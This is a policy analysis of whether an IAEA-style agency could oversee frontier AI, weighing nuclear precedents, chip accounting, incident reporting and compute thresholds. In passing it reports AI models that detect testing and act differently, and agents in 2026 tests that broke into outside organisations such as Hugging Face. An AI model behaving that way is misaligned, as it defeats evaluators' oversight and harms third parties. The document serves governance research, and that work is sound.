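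The agency also gives technical aid. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked at its projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They think such aid makes a weapons programme cheaper, but governments already considering a bomb might also ask for this kind of help. The selection problem therefore probably makes the treaty look more effective, and aid more dangerous, than they really are.

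Hymans (2011) studied Yugoslavia under Tito and argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons. One country is weak evidence for a general claim, but it shows that aid does not always bring a government closer to a bomb.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. He accepts that an energy programme gives a country more technical capacity, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. He attributes these restraints largely to policymakers who feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb and acted to prevent it. If Miller is right, inspections and conditions of supply are part of the reason energy programmes have rarely led to weapons, so that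 record is no argument for dropping them.

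## Proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model, and the objections

In May 2023 OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict the release of models. That same month The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called for a body modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also backed the idea by the end of June. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) notes his support but argues against the idea.

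The idea of an IAEA for AI is older than OpenAI's post. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) dates it to mid-2023, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists academic works from 2019 and 2021 that discussed the IAEA as a model.

The calls continued in 2026. In July Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, urged the UN to put technical staff where companies build frontier models. In September Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that polices the ban on chemical weapons, cited nuclear weapons as a precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). In November Guterres told a summit in Barbados that he wanted a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN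 chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). But the call he announced to reporters at the close asked governments only "to begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

### Four different agencies

People who want an "IAEA for AI" often want different things from it.

Some proponents mainly want inspections of computing sites. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes an agency that would know where the biggest data centres are and check that nobody was removing chips or smuggling out trained models. It would also audit the AI systems that companies trained or ran there.

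Others want common safety standards. Anne Bouverot, who ran France's 2025 AI summit, called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. According to Belfield, she also wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to finance computing in poorer countries. Those two proposals are closer to the IAEA's technical aid than to its inspections. The Elders also want poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI, and Belfield would have one agency set standards, provide aid and carry out inspections.

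The most ambitious version of such an agency would enforce a ban on the most dangerous AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, sorts AI by risk. Ordinary systems would need no international rules, and riskier ones would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very risky systems, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed.

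The IAEA has more power in some of these jobs than in others. Its inspections bind the states that have agreed to them, but its safety standards are mostly advice, and it can't enforce a ban on its own. Many AI proposals nevertheless combine inspection with safety, as OpenAI's did. The IAEA can review a power plant's safety only when a government invites it, although Belfield writes that it monitors plant safety to ensure that companies comply with agreed rules. An AI agency whose inspectors enforced safety standards would therefore have a power that governments refused to give the IAEA even after Chernobyl.

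### How researchers use the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, at least ten of which discuss the IAEA as a model. Most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits as well as its uses. Many favour combining features of several organisations, such as the bodies that oversee civil aviation and climate science, rather than copying one.

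Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use nuclear history to find terms for describing rivalry between great powers and to learn which plans failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. The failed plan of 1946 serves all three purposes. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude from it that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

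The review covers only works in English that engage closely with nuclear history. Someone who thinks comparing AI to nuclear technology is worthless is unlikely to write such a work, so the 43 works probably make researchers look more sympathetic to the comparison than they are.

### Whether governments agree on the danger

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and can say what it is. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, made the same point. The bombing of Japan had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, while experts still disagreed about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of such a risk in 2023 and worried that talk of it was distracting from harm AI was already doing, especially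 to minorities and people in developing countries.

Belfield answered that governments should test the models to find out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites results from such tests of frontier models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute found that the models could do cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. The models also succeeded over 60% of the time on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves, though the institute thought they were unlikely to manage it in the real world. These results show that models have some dangerous abilities, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

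The objection also overstates how much governments agreed about nuclear weapons. They knew what had happened at Hiroshima, yet they took 12 years to set up even a weak agency, and the Soviet Union opposed its inspections until 1963. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If they are right, a shared fear of AI may not lead to a similar agreement unless governments also share an interest in restricting it.

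American and Chinese leaders seem to have some of that fear. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Xi Jinping said in November 2026 that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and President Trump said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulation. But Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international inspectorate.

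### Software, and the buildings it comes from

Afina and Lewis's main objection is technical. A nuclear bomb requires special materials, which are hard to get and leave traces that inspectors can find. But AI is software with many ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open-source model. Stewart raised a similar objection, according to Hatz.

Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one is a physical process. By his figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A training run 10,000 times larger, which he thought possible by 2030, would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A site like that would be difficult to hide from a satellite or an electricity company.

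This is a good reply for the biggest training runs, but it helps little once a model exists. A thief can copy a trained model without removing anything from the building, and inspecting data centres won't recover the copy. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, admit that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

The amount of computing that inspectors should look for will also change. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in 20 years, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Several governments planned closer scrutiny of models at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes that much to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in four years, roughly a sixteenth of what GPT-4 took. Belfield says his proposals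 would be much less compelling if efficiency improved enough, or if companies learned to spread training across many sites.

Rost identifies a harder problem, which is that a test can show that an AI model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors face a similar limit, because they can't prove that a country has no hidden plant. But they can count centrifuges or measure uranium without being cleverer than the people who run a plant, and the uranium doesn't change when they measure it. Some AI models can tell that they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in one study Rost cites, and behave differently as a result.

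### Private companies and slow institutions

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hatz finds this difference noted throughout the literature, often as a reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be able to afford frontier training, and he thinks this small number makes oversight easier. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also expects computing to be easier to monitor than nuclear technology for this reason.

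Governments can also control these companies. Accascina describes how, in mid-2026, the US government used its export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then let about a hundred American institutions use it again two weeks later. The power to stop a frontier developer belongs to the country where the developer is based. Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't get the same assurance. He offers the IAEA as a precedent. But the IAEA has its weakest rights in the five nuclear-weapon states, and most frontier developers are in two of them, the United States and China.

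Hatz also records the objection that AI develops faster than international institutions can respond. Belfield conceded that his proposed agency could take "years or decades", but argued in 2024 that governments had taken the first steps. He expected an international network of government testing institutes to grow into an agency. The United States has since reversed some of those steps. Rost reports that it revoked federal AI safety requirements in January 2025 and later withdrew from the network's joint testing.

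### Whether the IAEA failed

Belfield quotes a critic who says the IAEA has "already failed" as a model, and replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Afina and Lewis reject the model for AI, but they call the agency "extraordinarily successful in its safeguarding", except in Iraq in the 1980s. They also wrote that it had so far helped to restrain Iran. Two years later, the Board found Iran in non-compliance and Israel began bombing.

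Both assessments are too generous about detection, since the first warning usually came from outside the agency. But the agency is not to blame for everything that happened after it reported a violation. Wasil shows that chemical weapons inspectors have had the same trouble after violations are reported. Their organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

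Rost rates the IAEA and several arrangements for governing AI on six qualities that political theorists expect of a legitimate authority. The table compares the IAEA with the UK's AI institute and with frontier developers' voluntary promises.

| Quality | IAEA | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people could reasonably accept the reasons for its decisions | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
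| Accountability: somebody can question those it oversees and impose consequences | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop what it oversees | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination: those affected can challenge its decisions | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: the right level of government decides | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: it keeps working under stress | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

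The IAEA gets low marks because countries can easily leave the NPT, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action, and the five nuclear-weapon states have privileges that other states lack.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements, based on a framework he devised, and he asks others to test them. The "strong" rating for accountability is hard to defend, because it requires that violators face consequences, which Rost himself says can take decades. Even with a lower rating, the IAEA would still be well ahead of the voluntary promises that mostly govern frontier developers now.

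### Inspection did not prevent the bombing

Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, but the 2025 bombing of Iran convinced him that it would not be enough. In his view, the IAEA already had the two things an AI agency would need: access to the important sites and a reputation for sticking to the facts. He writes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country.

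He exaggerates the agreement, since Iran disputed those conclusions. But the invasion of Iraq in 2003 supports his wider point.

Inspectors also have trouble with what Brundage calls the "last mile". They can measure how much uranium a country has enriched much more easily than they can find out whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. Brundage expects similar gaps in AI. An agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but not the thousand largest, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research.

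The best reply is that inspections can give diplomats time, as the 2015 deal with Iran was meant to do. Brundage thinks the war might not have happened if that deal had survived. Wasil likewise thinks a temporary AI agreement could be worthwhile if it gave researchers 10 or 30 years to learn how to control advanced AI.

This argument depends on how quickly a country or company could do something dangerous after breaking the rules. Brundage thinks that some important changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous work might still take months. If the dangerous step takes hours, governments could have no time to act even when inspectors detect the violation immediately.

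### What existed at the end of 2026

None of the international AI bodies operating in December 2026 resembles the IAEA's inspectorate.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others exchange views. The panel, which published its first assessment in July 2026, can summarise research but not prescribe policy. Neither body deals with military AI. At the UN, governments have so far chosen the critics' model over the IAEA's. The panel is close to what Afina and Lewis recommended in 2023, an agency inspired by the UN's climate science panel.

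China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 signatories, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. Its members cannot give it authority over the American companies that train many of the most capable models.

The United States and China have been talking directly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later neither government had said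 publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent described no way of checking the military promise. Doing so would be very hard because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed, which is a last-mile problem of the kind Brundage describes.

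A dispute over chips could also disrupt the talks. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, new American rules took effect that were meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened to retaliate. One analyst told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

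Companies have made promises too. On 29 September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Security on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to report known risks and build in ways to shut down their models, according to Libnanews' *Seguridad internacional de la AI* (2026). They also supported independent testing for malicious use and loss of control. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties. Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a country's market.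 Such a rule would give the promises some force, much as nuclear exporters made buyers accept inspections, but governments would first have to write it into their own laws.

None of these bodies or agreements gives anyone an international right to inspect a data centre, stop a company from training a model, or formally find a country in breach. The IAEA was also weak in 1957, but its Statute already contained the clause on voluntary safeguards that governments later used for NPT inspections. The UN's AI panel and the US–China dialogue have no such clause.

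## Which nuclear adaptations could work for private and fast-changing AI

Governments could borrow individual nuclear practices without founding an IAEA for AI. Seven have a plausible AI version: accounting for material, access to undeclared sites, prompt reporting of accidents, conditions that exporters attach to sales, peer review among operators, protection of trade secrets, and governments acting as intermediaries between inspectors and companies. Some suit AI much better than others, because private companies do most AI development and the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

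### Krawec's study of 24 tools

Krawec examined 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to assess a country's nuclear programme. She sorted them by whether the information comes from the government's own reports, the agency's inspections, or other material such as news and tips from other governments. For each tool, she looked for AI counterparts in model development and in computing hardware. She then asked how complex the tool would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discusses three tools in detail.

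| IAEA tool | How it works | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check them. | A public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Governments report more than they have to, such as extra trade data. | Developers publish summaries of their computing use, test results and incidents. | Medium, because it depends on companies' willingness |
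| Inventory list | A plant itemises all its nuclear material. | A data centre lists its chips and other hardware in confidence. | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand the list |

Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool would be to adopt, not how much it would reveal. A public database would miss a model that a company trains but never releases. An inventory list would reveal more, and its low rating applies only to an international version. The United States already requires some approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

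Her most useful advice is to check each kind of information against the others, as inspectors did in South Africa with uranium and electricity records. An AI agency could compare a company's chip list with the manufacturer's sales and the site's power use.

### Counting chips

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity number. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international register of who owns such chips and where they are.

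Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because inspectors can count them exactly. They also don't have to test every chip. If 5% of the chips in a data centre are fakes, an inspector who tests 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are fakes, the inspector needs to test about 300 for the same chance.

This works only if inspectors can recognise a fake. In 2026 the United States charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Inspectors who only read the stickers would have found nothing wrong, so they also have to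 check that the machines run.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be on site. The US export agency's records show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are on site now. Nvidia's chips often pass through distributors and many small resellers, and Nvidia is generally not liable for a later diversion unless it knew the reseller was planning one.

A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The method provides little information about chips in transit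 or in a warehouse. They would use it as a first check and send inspectors to high-risk sites or wherever something looked wrong.

Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen AI chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, much as a nuclear inspector can measure what enters and leaves a secret process without seeing inside.

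### Sites that nobody declared

An AI version of the Additional Protocol would let inspectors visit data centres that a government had not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware. The methods that need little or no access matter most at the start, because inspectors need a reason to ask for a visit.

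The largest sites are hard to hide, but a data centre with a few hundred chips looks like any other. AI has no equivalent of the cotton cloth that nuclear inspectors use, which can pick up uranium particles years after a plant has closed. A finished training run leaves electricity bills and logs, and a company can delete the logs. Inspectors would therefore need to arrive in time, or rely on a rule that made companies keep their records.

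*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that inspection takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The bigger obstacle is political, as the Additional Protocol showed. States were slow to accept it, and not all of them have.

### Reporting incidents

An AI notification rule would require a developer to tell governments quickly when one of its systems causes harm outside the company or escapes its controls. Two incidents in 2026 show what the rule would need.

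Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

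As at Chernobyl, an outsider noticed the first of these events before the responsible party reported it. But fallout shows that a reactor has failed, while the victim of a computer attack may not know whose system attacked them. A reporting deadline that started when the developer understood what had happened would have made no difference before 20 July. The rules would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and to report a suspected escape even if they don't yet know the cause.

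The trigger would have to be wider than in the 1986 convention, which covers only accidents that could affect another country. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so a copy of that rule might not have covered the July attack. A better rule would apply whenever an AI system gained unauthorised access to computers outside its test environment.

Governments could probably agree on such a rule quickly, because it would not let foreigners into a data centre or require anyone to define a dangerous model. Developers would resist most, because they would have to disclose their failures to regulators, customers and possibly rivals. Confidential reports would reduce that exposure, but developers would still have to identify themselves to the victims of an attack.

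### Conditions on the sale of chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would copy the nuclear exporters' rules. Only countries that accepted international oversight of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. A government could set a similar condition at home by letting companies gather huge numbers of chips only if they accepted inspection. This would apply to private developers directly, whereas the nuclear exporters' rules reached private companies only through the buyer's government.

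Smuggling is an obvious weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US export agency has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited private auditors do some of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet.

Exporters would also lose leverage after a sale faster than they do with reactors, because a reactor needs fuel for decades while a chip keeps working without its maker. Newer chips do make old ones less competitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, or 3.7-fold over five years. But it also estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, or 243-fold over five. A country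 cut off from new chips could therefore do more and more with its old ones, as long as it learned the new methods.

Requiring companies to accept inspection in return for chips would not restrain the main supplier, the United States. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Only the American government could impose the requirement on American companies.

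### Reviewers inside the companies

Unlike the American nuclear operators that founded INPO, frontier AI developers compete for customers, so a reviewer from OpenAI could learn commercially useful information in a few weeks at Anthropic. Peer review would probably work only if governments made developers share liability for serious accidents, as reactor owners do, and if independent reviewers replaced rivals' staff.

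In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and internal tests that a visitor might miss. But the company issues the invitation and could withdraw it. The evaluators' usefulness also depends largely on whether they can publish bad findings or take them to a government without the company's approval.

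The agents in the July attack were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a reviewer who saw only finished models would have missed them. OpenAI's staff needed a week after the attack ended to connect it to their agents. An evaluator would have to watch agents as they worked and have the authority to get a test stopped.

Companies might also hide things from an evaluator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scale that Brundage and colleagues developed for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and they judged it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

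### Keeping trade secrets

Some of the protections in the 1971 inspection rules would transfer easily to AI, such as letting a government reject an inspector or making inspectors study sensitive designs on site. But AI secrets are easier to take from an inspection. An inspector might remember a training method that a rival could use the next day, whereas someone who has seen an enrichment plant still has to build one. Trager and colleagues give the example of an advance that makes computing ten times more efficient. Its owner would not want to explain it to an international regulator, even though the regulator would need to know that the regulator's thresholds were now too high.

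As a partial solution, they suggest that a regulator that knows how much computing a model took and how well it performs on tests can estimate the gain in efficiency without learning the method. For more sensitive matters, they point to the IAEA's handling of foreign intelligence, which only a few staff may see. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the reason for it, though other governments would then have less reason to accept it.

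Concern about protecting secrets can prevent an agreement. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because of concern about proprietary information. An AI agency would also have to keep out hackers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. An agency that collected several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

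### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by keeping international inspectors out of the leading companies. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries. To pass, a country would need laws that met international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The standards might require licences for three things:

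- training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- running a company that trains large models
- operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

National regulators would issue the licences and inspect the companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The plan borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

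Members would penalise uncertified countries through trade. They would refuse products that relied on those countries' AI, and could refuse to sell them chips. The organisation could also require members to write these restrictions into their own laws before certifying them. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its law, whereas the Security Council punishes nobody until its members agree to act. Making penalties the default is the plan's best feature, and it resembles the snapback rule in the 2015 deal with Iran.

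Restricting trade would work well against a small country with weak laws but would be much harder to use against the United States, because members would have to give up American AI products and perhaps American chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, others might follow, and they expect trade controls on software to be difficult. The leading powers could thus end up as lightly supervised as the nuclear-weapon states, though because of their economic weight rather than a treaty.

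National regulators can also be too close to the industry they oversee, as Japan's was before Fukushima. A certifier would have to examine what a regulator had done as well as the law that created it.

The scheme covers only civilian systems, so military AI would remain outside it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur in national AI rules. The rules for those fields are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether secret rules exist. A developer could avoid the certifier's oversight by doing a project for the military.

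### Six years of delay

Suppose governments agree to inspect every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and changing that threshold takes them six years, about as long as the Additional Protocol took. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, in that time. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach at the start would then take about 1.4 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

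The rate is very uncertain. The threefold figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher estimate. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 tests. They then measured how much ability rose with computing among models trained in the same way, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing added about 0.168 points of ability, and better methods added 0.297 points a year:

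Yearly fall in computing needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is the weak part because it comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Separately, the families give yearly falls of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no fall) to 50. An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found a 44-fold fall over seven years for one level of image recognition, or about 1.7-fold a year.

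| Yearly fall | Basis | Fall over six years | What 10²⁶ operations becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest estimate by Ho and colleagues | None | 10²⁶ |
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | About 26-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 729-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 6 | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | About 47,000-fold | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

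The table leaves out the 50-fold rate because extending it for six years would imply, implausibly, that a single advanced chip could finish a training run in under a minute.

If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for three months. After six years at the threefold rate, it would take 130 chips for a month. At the sixfold rate, one chip could do the arithmetic in about two months, though it might not have enough memory. Both would be below the 1,000-chip limit that Trager and colleagues suggest for data centres.

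Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to cover only the few largest projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors will need to monitor a growing share of the world's computing, which implies a falling threshold. A rising threshold follows the newest models, whose dangers nobody yet knows, while a falling one is meant to keep a known danger from spreading. At the threefold rate, a falling threshold would soon cover thousands of ordinary companies and universities. Inspectors could probably sustain a rising threshold for many years but a falling one for only a few.

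Some dangerous changes would fall below any threshold. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training using ten examples, for less than $0.20.

### Rules that can change faster

The simplest remedy is to put the numbers in a technical annex that a majority can change. The IAEA's 1971 rules did something similar by leaving "significant quantity" undefined, which let the agency set it at 8 kg of plutonium without amending hundreds of agreements. If changes to the annex required consensus, one member could block them. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporters that decides by consensus. But the United States and China may refuse to join an agreement that a majority could tighten against their wishes.

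An expiry date forces governments to review a rule, but the rule lapses if they can't agree. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire in 2026 along with its inspections, which Russia had already stopped. Some limits in the 2015 Iran deal were set to expire, which gave President Trump a reason to abandon it. Having the threshold tighten automatically unless governments voted to keep it unchanged would be safer.

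The fastest option is to delegate updates to the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission can revise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI law without the full approval of Parliament. The paper proposes an international expert panel that would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one with less computing. The panel would depend on tests of what models can do, which are still imprecise, so the paper recommends a wide safety margin.

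Governments might object to losing control, as Russia did when the IAEA's staff changed how they planned inspections. They could let the panel move the threshold only within an agreed range and let a majority of governments overrule it. That combination looks better than an annex or an expiry date alone, because the threshold would keep changing even when governments were deadlocked.

Designers can also rely less on numbers. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) advise building certification around lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. Ethics training would be hard to enforce in any useful way, but duties to report incidents and keep records would stay relevant for just as long.

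### Which adaptations to try first

The following order favours measures that governments could adopt soon and that would still be useful after six years of falling computing needs.

1. **Incident notification.** It doesn't depend on a computing threshold, and it would give governments evidence for deciding what else they need.
2. **Registers of chips and data centres.** Inspectors can't verify much without them. They are most valuable now, while the most capable models still need tens of thousands of chips, and a register started late would miss the chips already sold.
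3. **Conditions on chips.** These offer the strongest incentive to cooperate, but the leverage will shrink as old chips become more useful.
4. **Protection of trade secrets.** It reveals nothing by itself, but developers and their governments are unlikely to admit inspectors without it.
5. **Certification of countries.** Any scheme needs national laws to bind companies. Checking those laws from outside would help most in countries with few frontier developers.
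6. **Access to undeclared sites.** Governments resist it, and it would become less useful if dangerous training moved to small sites.
7. **Peer review among developers.** Rivalry makes it a poor fit, and independent evaluators could do most of the same work if companies gave them enough access.
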